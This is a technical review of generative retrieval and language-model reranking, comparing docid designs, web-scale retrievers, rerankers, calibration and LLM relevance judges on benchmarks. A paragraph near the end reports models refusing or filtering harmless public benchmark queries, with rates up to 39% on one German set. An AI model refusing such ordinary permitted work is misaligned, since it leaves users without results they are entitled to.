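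Larger models did not consistently do better with codes, in line with the 11-billion-parameter model's poor result in 2023. Cai and colleagues think this is because ordinary words appear often in a language model's earlier training, while code tokens have to be learned from scratch. They made only one pass through the training data, which may have been too little. The two systems also searched different collections, Wikipedia for snippets and a million MS MARCO passages for codes, so the experiment does not show that snippets are better docids than codes.

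Snippets also do well on LIMIT, an artificial test designed to expose a theoretical weakness of dense retrieval. In *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026), two snippet systems, SEAL and MINDER, placed 92% and 99% of the relevant documents in the top two. Dense retrievers placed fewer than 3% there, and BM25 placed 86%. The high score for BM25 suggests that word matching is mostly enough to do well on this test, and copying a snippet from a document is a kind of word matching. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the model wrote snippets that also appear in irrelevant documents. Snippet systems also need an index of the text to look up the snippets. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, the index for MINDER takes 12 gigabytes, about half as much as the index for dense retrieval.

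In *A Systematic Study of Semantic ID Spaces for Generative Information Retrieval* (October 2026), Allal, Randrianarivo and Lamprier trained the same small T5 model on 319,927 MS MARCO documents with dozens of codes, changing only the code design. The codes were based on product quantization, residual quantization or both. The best one splits each document's vector in two and encodes each half with eight residual steps, which gives a docid of 16 tokens. It scored 46.3 MRR@10.

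The details of the code mattered less than whether each document had its own. Scores collapsed when more than 10% of the codes were duplicates, since a model cannot tell apart two documents with the same code. The 60 designs with fewer duplicates all scored within four points of each other. A large number of possible codes does not guarantee unique ones. Four tokens with 256 values each allow 4.3 billion combinations, but one such design gave unique codes to only 66% of the collection and scored 26.2, because similar documents share the same few combinations. A residual code of the same length, with 512 values per token and codebooks trained together, kept 95% of codes unique and scored 44.0.

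Allal and colleagues can therefore reject a bad code before training a retriever, but none of their measures predicts which of the acceptable codes will do best. The 46.3 also cannot be compared with PAG's 38.5, because it was measured on a collection that is 27 times smaller and contains whole documents instead of passages. The study has no dense retriever for comparison, so it is evidence about how to build generative retrieval but not about whether to use it.

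### Web pages and products

Generative retrievers for videos, products and advertising keywords already choose among 100 million to a billion items. As far as its developers know, Octen's model is the first to cover hundreds of millions of individual web pages. With ordinary residual quantization, 51.5% of the first 100 million pages would have shared a code. Xu and colleagues at Octen avoided duplicates by having their software assign each page the nearest free second token within its group. If several pages have the same nearest token, the closest page gets it and the software tries the next nearest token for each of the others. Every code was unique, and 96% of pages received one of their eight nearest tokens.

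This model's accuracy holds up better with scale than that of the 2023 models. When the choice grew from 2 million pages to 201 million, the share of traffic for which it put the right page first fell by 4.7 points, to 59.6%, while dense retrieval lost 22.2 points and ended at 24.8%. With a dense retriever, each added page may happen to lie close to the query. The generative model has learned from clicks which pages people choose, so most added pages never come near the top.

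Its advantage is also largest at the first position, as the theory of pruning suggests. It leads the dense retriever that also uses click data by 13 points at ranking the right page first, but by only 4.5 points at ranking it in the top ten.

However, most of the model's success comes from queries that people had typed before. A lookup table that returns the page people previously clicked most for each query scores 58.9%, almost the same as the model. On repeated queries, which make up 62% of the traffic, the table is right 93.4% of the time and the model 88.2%. Xu and colleagues say that on these queries their model acts as a lossy copy of the table.

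The table has no answer to a new query, so new queries test whether the model learned anything more general. Generative retrieval handles them well only for pages that came up often in training. When at least 11 different training queries led to a page, the model ranked that page first for 30.9% of new queries for it. Dense retrieval did so for 17.2%, or 21.4% with click data. For pages with one to ten training queries, the model was right 14.3% of the time, compared with 24.3% for dense retrieval and 25.5% for BM25.

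In shopping, by contrast, *Differentiable Geometric Indexing for End-to-End Generative Retrieval* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study by Xidian University and Alibaba, treats popularity as a bias to remove. Its models score a code by multiplying vectors, so the result depends on the vectors' lengths as well as how closely their directions match. Training on popular products makes their vectors longer. If a popular product's vector has length 2 and matches the query's direction at 0.6, it scores 1.2 and beats a niche product of length 1 that matches at 0.9. Wang and colleagues give all vectors the same length, so only direction counts and the niche product ranks higher. In a test on web search logs, removing this step cut the share of correct first results by a third.

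In a seven-day test on a large shopping site, the system raised the rate at which users clicked on adverts by 1.27% and revenue per thousand displays by 1.11%. Both gains were statistically significant. The generative model only added candidates to those from the existing word-based and vector-based retrievers, so the test shows that such a model finds products the others miss, but not whether it could replace them.

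### The cost of adding a document

Metzler and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that having to retrain a model for new pages is a drawback, and Octen's figures show how much work it takes. After a first round of training on the original pages, Octen added the second 100 million pages in four more rounds. Restarting training damaged what the model had already learned. Accuracy dropped by 4.6 points at the start of one round and 3.6 at the start of another before it recovered and improved. All the training on codes took about 1,000 hours of work by a high-end graphics processor, compared with 23 hours for the part of the dense retriever that Octen trained. The finished model needs about 10 gigabytes of memory to run, while an exact dense index needs 412.

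The model still had trouble finding the new pages. It put the right page first for 26.9% of the traffic to them, compared with 78.0% for old pages. A typical new page had two training queries, while a typical old page had 98. Pages that nobody had clicked on before received 19% of the test traffic, and the model could not name any of them because they had no docid.

Xu and colleagues attribute the limit to how often the model trains on each page, not to how many pages its parameters can store. In one experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters trained on each query-page pair 16 times and recalled the right page for 67.4% of its training queries. A model 23 times larger trained on each pair twice and recalled the right page for 64.3%. Too little repetition may also explain why larger models did not help in the studies of 2023 and 2025.

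Repeating queries in training improved accuracy only on those queries. On unseen queries, the small model's accuracy fell from 17.9% to 14.5% as the repeats increased. Varied queries worked better. When each page came with 16 different queries instead of two queries repeated eight times, accuracy on unseen queries rose from 18.6% to 30.6%. Pradeep and colleagues had similarly found that 100 synthetic queries for each passage worked better than 40. A search company could therefore generate varied queries for each new page, but it would still have to train the model on them.

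Another approach is to reduce what the model has to memorize. *Computed, not Memorized* (2026) computes docids so that the model needs no indexing task and trains only on query-docid pairs, which is meant to suit a growing corpus. On a fixed collection of about 110,000 Wikipedia documents, it put the right one first for 69.1% of questions. Pradeep and colleagues reached roughly the same result, 70.7%, on that collection in 2023, but they also trained on the documents.

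### Asking a chatbot for a web address

The models described so far were specially trained on a fixed list of documents. An ordinary chat model is trained on much of the web and may remember addresses without that special training. Xu and colleagues gave six leading models 5,000 queries from their web traffic, without a search tool, and asked for the page the user wanted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked the right address first for 37.5% of the queries, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 36.8%. Octen's much smaller model reached 59.8% on the same queries, at a fortieth of the cost or less.

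The chat models were better at naming the right website, which they did for about 52% of the queries, but after naming a plausible site they seldom listed good alternatives. On queries that were new to Octen's model, both kinds of model did poorly. GPT-6 Astra scored 8.4% and Octen's model scored 11.5%.

These scores are lower than the best in the biomedical test, but that test accepted any real paper, whereas here only one address counted as right. Octen's model also had advantages unrelated to memory. It had trained on clicks up to the month before the test and, unlike a chat model, could choose only from a list of real pages.

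## How well language models rank documents they are shown

GPT-6 Astra found the right page for little more than a third of queries when asked for a web address from memory. A reranker has an easier task, because its input contains the text of every candidate. In November 2026 Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how well models rerank BM25's top 100 documents for each query on 14 collections, scoring each new order by nDCG@10.

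MiniLM, the smallest model in the test, is a cross-encoder with 22.7 million parameters, trained to rank on MS MARCO. RankZephyr writes out an order for 20 passages at a time. GPT-4o-mini is a small OpenAI chat model from July 2024. It and Jev, the decision model, received the same instructions in three forms: answer a yes-or-no question about each passage, grade each passage from 0 to 3, or choose the best of all 100 passages. The table shows both models' results with the graded form, which was usually their most accurate.

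| Collection | BM25 | MiniLM | RankZephyr | Jev | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 (web questions) | 0.497 | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.707 | 0.748 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.595 | 0.745 | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.786 |
| SciFact | 0.679 | 0.687 | 0.759 | 0.795 | 0.740 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 0.236 | 0.347 | 0.381 | 0.412 | 0.324 |
| ArguAna | 0.401 | 0.417 | 0.439 | 0.415 | 0.190 |
| BRIGHT Biology | 0.181 | 0.118 | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.390 |
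| BRIGHT Earth Science | 0.281 | 0.186 | 0.298 | 0.339 | 0.488 |
| BRIGHT AoPS (competition mathematics) | 0.065 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| Mean of all 14 collections | 0.321 | 0.371 | 0.418 | 0.432 | 0.429 |

On the TREC 2019 web questions, GPT-4o-mini raised BM25's score by half. The prompt suited this collection unusually well because it defined its four grades as the TREC assessors did. But MiniLM scored only 0.016 less, and with 43 queries a gap that small could be chance. On DL-Hard, a harder set of web questions, MiniLM scored highest of all the systems, with 0.397 against GPT-4o-mini's 0.364. Across the eight collections outside BRIGHT, the two models each scored higher than the other on four.

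MiniLM does best on web questions because it was trained on the ones in MS MARCO, the source of the TREC passages. *Decision Models as Rerankers*, by Jakob Gruber, compared 31 reranking setups on 35 test sets, also in November 2026. MiniLM scored 0.701 on the two TREC sets, close to systems hundreds of times its size, but ranked 28th or lower on every other kind of material.

### When the right document is a counterargument

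GPT-4o-mini made the ranking much worse on ArguAna, where the query is a whole argument and the right result is its best counterargument. It scored 0.190 on average, less than half of BM25's score. Each query has one right document, which earns 1 if it comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.29 if it comes tenth and 0 if it comes lower. The counterargument was therefore missing from the top ten for at least a third of the queries.

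The instructions fit this task badly because a query such as an argument for banning smoking in parks has no answer. In the yes-or-no form, the reader judges whether the passage answers the query. In the graded form, grade 3 is reserved for a passage that is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. A careful reader who applied these definitions might give a rebuttal grade 1, which is for text that seems related but does not answer the query. The same reader could easily give a higher grade to a passage that makes the same case for the ban in other words.

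The wording cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Jev had the same instructions and still beat BM25, with 0.415 for grades and 0.472 for yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o-mini may have applied the definitions more literally. It scored 0.372 when told to choose the most relevant passage, an instruction that does not mention answers, but this is weak support because this form also left much of BM25's order in place. A Qwen3 reranker with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 0.685, so the counterargument was among BM25's candidates for at least 68% of the queries, and a small model could find it.

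Ebrahimi and colleagues did not try the obvious experiment of asking for a counterargument, though rewording the request may not be enough for every model. *Every Clause Counts* (2026) tests whether rerankers obey an added condition, such as a particular audience, format or source, and gives higher scores to rankings that follow the instruction more closely. RankZephyr scored 14.5 and GPT-4o 33.5. GPT-4o did well on conditions it could check in the text, such as a required keyword (63.0), but badly on the intended audience (7.4) and length (10.2). A request for a counterargument also specifies the kind of text wanted, beyond its topic.

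The paper's own reranker scored 50.9 by splitting a request into small questions and multiplying the probabilities that each answer is yes. For a request in ArguAna, the questions might be whether a passage is about smoking in parks and whether it argues against a ban on it. A rebuttal with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would score 0.72, while a passage in favour of the ban, with 0.95 and 0.05, would score about 0.05.

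Rerankers have trouble with arguments elsewhere too. On Touché-2020, a collection of arguments about disputed questions, BM25 scored 0.442 in Gruber's test, and none of the 31 setups matched that score. The best, a Qwen3 reranker with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.411. Gruber's yes-or-no question counted a passage as relevant if it answered, supported or contradicted the query, so a better definition of relevance did not solve the problem on this collection.

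### Forum posts and competition problems

Larger models have a clear advantage on BRIGHT, where the query is often a long forum post and the relevant page explains something the poster needs to know. GPT-4o-mini raised BM25's score by at least half on each of the five forum collections, and on Biology it raised the score from 0.181 to 0.390. MiniLM scored below BM25 on all five collections, and monoT5, which has 3 billion parameters, scored below it on four.

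Training on MS MARCO teaches a model to look for a passage that contains the answer to a short question. A biology post may describe an observation, and the helpful page may cover the underlying mechanism without mentioning the observation. Long posts add to the difficulty because they use up much of the 512 tokens that MiniLM and monoT5 accept for the query and passage together. The comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of input length.

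No system in the main comparison scored above 0.11 on AoPS, where the right document is a solved problem that depends on the same theorem as the query. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.076, barely above BM25's 0.065. Later systems have done slightly better. The best setup Gruber lists, which uses a decision model from Perplexity, scored 0.148.

GPT-4o-mini, the 2024 chat model, still does well on the forum posts. It scored 0.390 on Biology, while none of the ten setups that did best on BRIGHT as a whole in Gruber's test scored above 0.340. BM25 scored 0.181 in both studies, so the candidate lists were probably much the same. Gruber cut every candidate to its first 512 tokens, which may have removed some useful text.

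### Choosing one passage out of a hundred

Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the third form of instruction, a single choice among all 100 passages, "fails catastrophically". On the TREC 2019 queries, Jev scored 0.551 with it and GPT-4o-mini 0.518, little better than BM25's 0.497. The researchers attribute the poor results to listwise prompting itself, because models use information less well in the middle of a long input than at either end, and 100 passages contain many distractions.

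Other results in the same study point to narrower causes, one of which is the limit on request length. Jev accepts 64,000 tokens per request, and when a query's candidates did not fit, the software kept BM25's order. The full-length version failed altogether on ten of the 14 collections, and the reported scores come from runs that shortened every passage until the request fit.

The form of the question matters more on the TREC queries, whose passages are too short for overflow to explain the poor results. A Choice returns probabilities that add up to 1, so one or two strong candidates can take nearly all the probability and leave the others with almost identical scores near zero. That is enough to find the single best passage, but nDCG@10 scores the whole top ten. Jev's Choice lost little on SciFact, where most claims have only one relevant abstract (0.775 against 0.795 for grades), and gained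 on ArguAna (0.448 against 0.415). It lost a lot on TREC-COVID, where each query has many relevant papers (0.652 against 0.835).

In *Project Greenhouse*, a University of Waterloo research programme, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) put all 100 TREC passages into one request to Jev but asked it to grade each one. Jev scored 0.736 on the 2019 queries and 0.715 on the 2020 queries. Ebrahimi and colleagues, who sent 20 passages at a time, got 0.707 and 0.686 with an earlier version. Jev therefore did no visibly worse when it saw 100 passages at once, as long as it had to judge each of them.

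RankZephyr is further evidence that the listwise approach is not at fault. It orders lists of 20 passages at a time and had the highest score on the TREC 2020 queries, 0.711. Jev also did better with a tournament, in which it picked the best passages from small groups and then compared those in a final round. Its TREC 2019 score rose from 0.551 to 0.623, and it scored 0.800 on SciFact and 0.121 on AoPS, both higher than its scores with grades. The tournament failed on four BRIGHT collections because some documents were too long for even nine of them to fit in the final round.

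By November 2026, several models could also choose from 100 passages in one step, but whether this worked depended on the model. Gruber tested eight decision models this way. Perplexity's Decider v1.3 averaged 0.712 on the two TREC sets and scored 0.802 on SciFact, and only 60 of its 6,003 queries needed a fallback because the provider rejected the request. Nace's Drex Max v1.1 scored 0.525 on SciFact when it chose in one step, well below BM25, and 0.793 when it was asked about each passage separately.

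### How much of the order comes from BM25

A good score for a single choice may partly be BM25's work, since the candidates arrive in BM25's order. Ebrahimi and colleagues observed that Jev tends to favour the first option, and the first option is the passage that BM25 already ranked highest. To measure this effect, Gruber shuffled the candidates and ran the models again. On SciFact, where BM25 alone scores 0.679, the results were:

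| Model | BM25's order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 0.787 | 0.657 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.782 | 0.793 |
| Gemini Decision 1 (Google) | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| Drex Max v1.1 (Nace) | 0.525 | 0.180 |

Decider v1.2 judged passages well when given them one at a time, scoring 0.800, but it did worse than BM25 when given 100 in shuffled order. Its successor, Decider v1.3, lost less than half as much from shuffling. Its average loss across all 35 test sets was 0.015. The loss was only 0.006 on BRIGHT, because BM25's order contains little useful information there.

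Gruber argues that relying on the input order does no harm in an ordinary search engine, since the first stage's order is mostly right. That is reasonable for users, but it also means that BM25 deserves part of the credit for benchmark results. The advantage of relying on that order disappears if an engine merges the results of two retrievers without ranking the merged list.

Tied scores also make BM25's contribution hard to see, because both studies order tied documents by their BM25 rank. GPT-6 Luna rounds its probabilities, and on SciFact it gave a query's 100 candidates only four or five different scores. For 32% of the queries, its top ten was identical to BM25's. Jev rounds to two decimals, which usually matters little, but on Touché-2020 its benchmark score fell from 0.346 to 0.279 when Gruber broke the ties at random.

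### Results for the models of 2026

GPT-4o-mini was more than two years old when Ebrahimi and colleagues published their comparison. Lin and colleagues tested a newer OpenAI model from 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, which reranked BM25's top 100 passages in overlapping windows of 20, as in RankGPT. The table also includes Gaggle, a 3-billion-parameter reranker that Lin's team built from scratch, and a perfect reranker, which sorts the same passages by their human grades.

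| Collection | BM25 | monoT5 (3 billion parameters) | Gaggle | GPT-6.1 Sol | Perfect reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 0.506 | 0.719 | 0.757 | 0.750 | 0.892 |
| TREC 2020 | 0.480 | 0.689 | 0.723 | 0.729 | 0.871 |
| TREC 2021 | 0.446 | 0.665 | 0.714 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| TREC 2022 | 0.269 | 0.497 | 0.533 | 0.548 | 0.678 |
| TREC 2023 | 0.263 | 0.450 | 0.480 | 0.513 | 0.669 |
| Mean of 7 BEIR collections | 0.398 | 0.520 | 0.547 | 0.572 | 0.735 |

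Scores on the TREC 2019 queries have barely changed in three years. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.750 and GPT-4o-mini 0.748, while GPT-4, a 2023 model, scores 0.756 in the tables of *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025). On BEIR, GPT-6.1 Sol is well ahead of the GPT-4 scores in the same tables on SciFact (0.821 against 0.750) and on Robust04, a news collection (0.668 against 0.576), but it is no better on TREC-COVID or TREC-News. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol with minimal reasoning, so it may be able to score higher.

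Much smaller models that specialise in ranking come close. Gaggle trails GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.012 on the TREC average and by 0.025 on BEIR. *Re³Rank* (2026) found similar gaps on a different group of nine datasets. In its tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read all the candidates in one prompt, at their default reasoning effort, and named the ten most useful. They scored 84.9 and 83.6 nDCG@10. A specialised reranker with 4 billion parameters placed 2.5 percentage points fewer of the relevant documents in its top three than Sol did, and 1.2 points fewer than Luna. When its input also listed the entities needed to answer the question, the small model reached 86.1 nDCG@10, higher than either GPT model.

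A language model can also make a ranking worse. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared 20 reranker configurations on 93 queries. The score was 0.454 without reranking, but fell to 0.405 when a language model ordered the passages in windows of ten, and to 0.354 in windows of five. MiniLM scored highest, at 0.496, but several trained rerankers also scored below the original order. The test had too few queries to judge any method conclusively, but its results are a reason to test a reranker on one's own documents before using it.

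Some newer models also return no ranking for certain queries, whereas BM25 always returns one if some words match. In Gruber's test, GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the queries. Google's content filter blocked 6.8% of those sent to Gemini Decision 1, because of words in the candidate documents, and up to 39% on one set of long German documents. The queries were harmless and came from public benchmarks. Gruber gave every unanswered query a score of 0, which lowered both models' averages. For such queries, a search engine could show the first stage's order instead.

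### Queries newer than the training data

Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that Jev or GPT-4o-mini may have been trained on the test collections, a concern the RankGPT team also had about GPT-4. To avoid this problem, Abdallah and colleagues built a test set in 2025 called FutureQueryEval. It has 148 queries on seven topics, such as technology, sport and politics, with documents that appeared after April 2025. They graded the documents by hand from 0 to 2 and confirmed that GPT-4 had no information about the events in the queries.

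Rerankers still improved on BM25, which scored 0.464. MiniLM scored 0.555, monoT5 0.608 and RankZephyr 0.627. RankZephyr's training ended in 2023, before these events, so its gain of 0.163 over BM25 must come from reading the passages rather than from memory.

Abdallah and colleagues instead emphasise a drop of 5% to 15% from the standard benchmarks to the new queries. They conclude that standard tests overstate how well rerankers generalise. The comparison is hard to interpret because the two sets of queries differ in more than age. BM25, which stores no knowledge of events, also scores lower on FutureQueryEval than on the TREC 2019 queries. RankZephyr's gain over BM25 on FutureQueryEval is smaller than its gain of about 0.24 on TREC 2019, where the passages come from its training collection. But it is larger than its gain of about 0.07 on SciFact, which is also older than the model.

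A few rerankers did very poorly on the new queries, but some of these failures look like software faults. InRanker, a compressed version of monoT5, scored 0.324, far below BM25. In another test in the same paper, three InRanker models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters all put a correct passage first for exactly 15.90% of questions, fewer than BM25 did. Models of such different sizes would be very unlikely to match to two decimals unless the setup was faulty.

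Tests of this kind go out of date. Models released in late 2026 were probably trained on text about events of spring 2025, so FutureQueryEval can no longer show whether they rank from memory. Anyone can check Gaggle another way, by searching its training data for the test queries, because Lin and colleagues published everything that went into it. This is impossible with GPT-6.1 Sol. Four of the seven BEIR collections used to test Gaggle were not in the data that taught it to rank, and it beat monoT5 on all four.

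### The ceiling and the cost of raising it

The perfect reranker in the table scores well below 1 because BM25's top 100 leaves out some relevant documents. On NFCorpus, a nutrition collection, it reaches only 0.544. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.398 there, 73% of that maximum, and reached 88% of the maximum on the financial questions of FiQA. In BRIGHT's two collections of theorem questions, the top 100 contains a relevant document for only 18% to 20% of the queries, so no reranker can score above about 0.20. The best scores in Gruber's test on these collections, 0.142 and 0.124, are therefore stronger than they appear.

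Better ranking would not close all of the remaining gap. The perfect reranker follows the assessors' grades exactly, including their mistakes, and treats every ungraded document as irrelevant, so a model that correctly disagreed with a grade would lose points.

Giving a reranker more candidates, such as 1,000 instead of 100, can raise the best result it could achieve but doesn't always improve its actual results. *Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) tested the best existing rerankers on candidates from strong dense retrievers. The rerankers improved the results at first, but the benefit shrank as they scored more documents, and beyond a certain point they could make the results worse.

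Even a low error rate can cause this. Suppose a reranker mistakenly scores one in 500 irrelevant documents above the right one. Among 100 candidates, that is 0.2 documents on average, so the right one usually stays first. Among 10,000, it is 20, enough to push the right one off the first page. In practice, documents far down the list are often easier to reject, so the error rate should fall with depth, but the finding implies that it does not fall fast enough to offset the larger number of candidates. The first stage helps by keeping most of the misleading documents away from the reranker.

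The same pattern appears when a reranker prepares documents for another program. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) measured the quality of a research agent's answers after a model had reranked its top 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 documents. The answers improved with more documents up to about 30 on one set of questions and 40 on another, then levelled off and in some cases got worse. The paper suggests that the first 30 or 40 already contained most of the relevant documents, and that the long input made the reranker less accurate.

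A reranker can also do poorly because it receives too little of each document. Gruber tested 31 systems on 10,000 German documents with a median length of 8,390 tokens, using queries whose answers could be anywhere in the text. When the systems received only the first 1,024 tokens of each document, all of them ranked the results worse than a good dense retriever had. With 8,192 tokens, 23 did significantly better than the retriever. Voyage Rerank 2.5, a commercial model, scored 0.454 with the short version and 0.664 with the long one, compared with 0.550 for the retriever alone.

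Users cannot always tell from a model's documentation how much of a document the model processes. Gruber placed a sentence that answered the query near the start of a German document of about 7,000 tokens, and Cohere's Rerank 3.5 gave the document a relevance score of 0.85. When he moved the sentence past the first 5,000 tokens, the score dropped to 0.02, the same as for a copy without the sentence.

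### When a model also supplies the grades

The TREC scores above depend on human assessors, who are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask language models to grade documents instead. The best-known tool, UMBRELA, prompts GPT-4o with the TREC definitions of relevance. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* that grading and reranking are the same task, since both predict whether a document is relevant to a query. To test this, they used eight rerankers as judges. They either took the model's "true" or "false" output as the judgment or counted every document above a certain score as relevant.

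Two statistics compare the judges with the TREC assessors of 2019 to 2023. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on individual documents, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. UMBRELA's kappa was 0.499 for 2019, and the best reranker's was 0.459. That is only moderate agreement, but even two human assessors often disagree. Kendall's tau compares the order in which two sets of grades rank the competing search systems. UMBRELA's tau was 0.946 for 2019 on one common measure, so it reversed about 18 of the 666 possible pairs among the 37 systems. A reranker did at least as well as UMBRELA in 40% to 50% of the comparisons.

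Relevance labels made by a language model can agree with human labels on the overall ranking of search systems and still be badly wrong about one system. Suppose a reranker gives five passages scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and researchers label every passage scoring above 0.5 as relevant. The reranker puts the three passages labeled relevant first, so it gets a perfect score even if a human would have rejected all three. Researchers call this problem circularity.

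Meng and colleagues had each judge evaluate BM25 and all eight rerankers. Each judge rated its own reranker highest, then other sizes of the same model, and then the rest. Judges that did not write out their reasoning also gave higher ratings to other rerankers that skipped this step. The reranker judges often rated BM25 higher than UMBRELA did as well.

Using a different model as the judge keeps a model from grading its own rankings, but it may not remove the bias, because many rerankers are trained on the rankings of larger models. RankZephyr was trained on rankings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and UMBRELA runs on GPT-4o, so the two may share preferences that human assessors do not have. Meng and colleagues tested eight rerankers, but not RankZephyr.

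## Whether ranking needs generated text

A model that specialises in ranking can come close to GPT-6.1 Sol while returning only one score per passage. GPT-6.1 Sol and RankZephyr write out a ranking, which takes longer. Generating text could still help, because a model that writes out a ranking can compare the passages with each other, and a model that first writes out its reasoning might judge difficult passages better.

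### One base model, two kinds of training

The most careful study of rerankers that write nothing appeared in October 2026. Earlier reports had compared Jev, the commercial decision model, with rerankers built on other and mostly smaller language models. Nobody could tell whether Jev's good results came from its training or from the model underneath. Dinzinger and colleagues removed this problem by starting from the same base models. They took six of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, and compared three versions of each:

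- The untuned chat model, which they asked whether a passage answers the query.
- A decision model that other developers had made from it. This was Kev at every size, plus Cloudflare's Clef-flash at 9 billion parameters and Clef at 27 billion.
- A reranker made from it by training on relevance labels. Alibaba and the developers of a model family called Prism had released these for the smaller sizes. Dinzinger and colleagues trained their own at 9 and 27 billion.

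Every version reranked BM25's top 100 on ten collections: the TREC queries from 2019 to 2023 and five BEIR datasets. The table gives the average nDCG@10, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the best decision model and the best reranker at each size. BM25 alone scores 43.2.

| Parameters | Untuned | Decision model | Reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 26.6 | 27.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.8 billion | 33.9 | 34.2 | 57.1 |
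| 4 billion | 52.4 | 49.9 | 58.7 |
| 8 billion | 51.1 | 51.7 | 59.4 |
| 9 billion | 53.1 | 53.8 | 59.4 |
| 27 billion | 56.4 | 60.1 | 59.6 |

Among models with up to 9 billion parameters, the rerankers lead by 5 to 29 points, and decision training barely improves the untuned model. The two smallest chat models rank worse than BM25, even after decision training. Training on relevance labels raises the smallest one to about the level of an untuned model 45 times its size.

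The rerankers trained on MS MARCO, which also supplies the passages that the TREC queries search, and this may have helped them there. But they also led by 5 to 24 points on the three collections that none of the models had trained on. The lead did not depend on undisclosed training methods either, since the 9-billion-parameter reranker that Dinzinger and colleagues trained on MS MARCO alone, with standard methods, did as well as Prism.

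At 27 billion parameters, the two kinds of training tie. Kev's developer trained this version differently from the smaller ones, adjusting all of the model's parameters and using longer inputs, so the tie may be due to size, these changes, or both. Size alone is not enough, since Clef starts from the same model and scores 54.8, below the untuned version.

Dinzinger and colleagues conclude that anyone who needs a reranker should train one. Their conclusion applies to the open decision models of October 2026, which were at most a month old. Jev itself scored 59.1 on the same collections, about the same as the rerankers with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

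### Written orders and sorted scores

The decision models and the rerankers both return a probability without generating text, so the gap between them comes from training and is not evidence for or against text generation. Dinzinger and colleagues also list other systems on the same ten collections, which allows a rough comparison. RankZephyr, which writes out its rankings as text, averages 57.3. Alibaba's Qwen3-Reranker with 8 billion parameters, which scores each passage by the probability of "yes", averages 59.4.

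More than half of this gap comes from Touché-2020, a collection of arguments on which RankZephyr scores 31.1 and the Qwen reranker 43.1. On the other nine collections the gap averages 0.9 points, and RankZephyr is ahead on the TREC queries of 2019, 2020 and 2021. RankZephyr is also two years older and is built on a different language model. The comparison therefore shows that a reranker can work without writing out its ranking as text, but it doesn't show that writing it out makes the results worse.

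GPT-4's written rankings are a stronger test because GPT-4 is a far larger model. Its published scores cover seven of the ten collections and average 61.6. The Qwen reranker averages 61.5 on the same seven.

A model can also compare passages without generating text. Gruber's *Decision Models as Rerankers* describes a listwise model called FIRST. Its prompt contains several labelled passages, as in RankGPT, but the software ranks the passages by how probable each label is as the first token of the answer, so it doesn't need the rest of the answer. The Set-Encoder, a much smaller model in the list of Dinzinger and colleagues, lets passages influence each other's scores and averages 59.0.

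Seeing the other passages helped only the largest decision models. The 27-billion-parameter Kev model gained about one point when all 100 candidates were in one request, while the 8-billion-parameter version lost 13. The likely reason is input length. According to their documentation, two of the smaller Kev models were trained on inputs of at most 7,552 tokens, and 100 passages are far longer than that.

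### When the probability itself matters

A written order such as "2 > 4 > 1" ranks passage 4 above passage 1 but does not show whether passage 4 is relevant. A calibrated probability shows how likely a passage is to be relevant, which matters when software applies a cutoff, chooses how many passages to pass to a chatbot, or estimates how many relevant passages there are.

Dinzinger and colleagues measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort the judged passages into 15 bins by the probability the model gave them. In each bin, they compare the average probability with the share of passages that the TREC assessors marked relevant. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a model gives 100 passages a probability of 0.8, and 60 of them are relevant. It gives another 300 passages a probability of 0.1, and 30 of them are relevant. The gaps are 0.2 and 0,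 so the error is 0.05.

Jev had the lowest error in the study, 0.075, when asked whether the passage answers the query. In an earlier report, Jev was asked whether the passage is relevant, defined as answering the query or "contains information that directly addresses it". With that wording the error was 0.224. The ranking hardly changed, with an average nDCG@10 of 59.1 for the strict question and 60.5 for the loose one.

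The study counts a passage as relevant if assessors graded it 2 or higher, which requires some answer to the query. The loose question invites a "yes" for passages that are only on topic, so the probabilities come out too high for this standard. Nearly all the models that received a question, including the untuned ones, had higher errors with the loose wording. A developer who wants to use Jev's probabilities therefore has to put their own definition of relevance into the question and test it.

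Adding up passages' probabilities of relevance gives an estimate of how many are relevant. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give an expected count of 1.6. Jev's counts were off by 6.3 passages per query with the strict question and by 11.3 with the loose one. Always guessing the typical number for the collection would be off by 8.6, so Jev did worse than that with the loose question. The untuned Qwen model with 27 billion parameters gave the most accurate counts, which were off by 5.8.

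Good calibration does not make up for a poor ranking. Dinzinger and colleagues kept every passage with a probability of at least 0.5 and scored the resulting sets by F1, which is high only if most of the kept passages are relevant and most of the relevant ones are kept. At 4 billion parameters, Kev was better calibrated than the Prism reranker (calibration error 0.132 against 0.218) but kept a worse set (F1 42.6 against 51.0). At 27 billion, where the two ranked equally well, Kev was again better calibrated and kept the better set (57.2 against 48.3). The reranker's probabilities were too low at that size, so it kept only eight passages per query.

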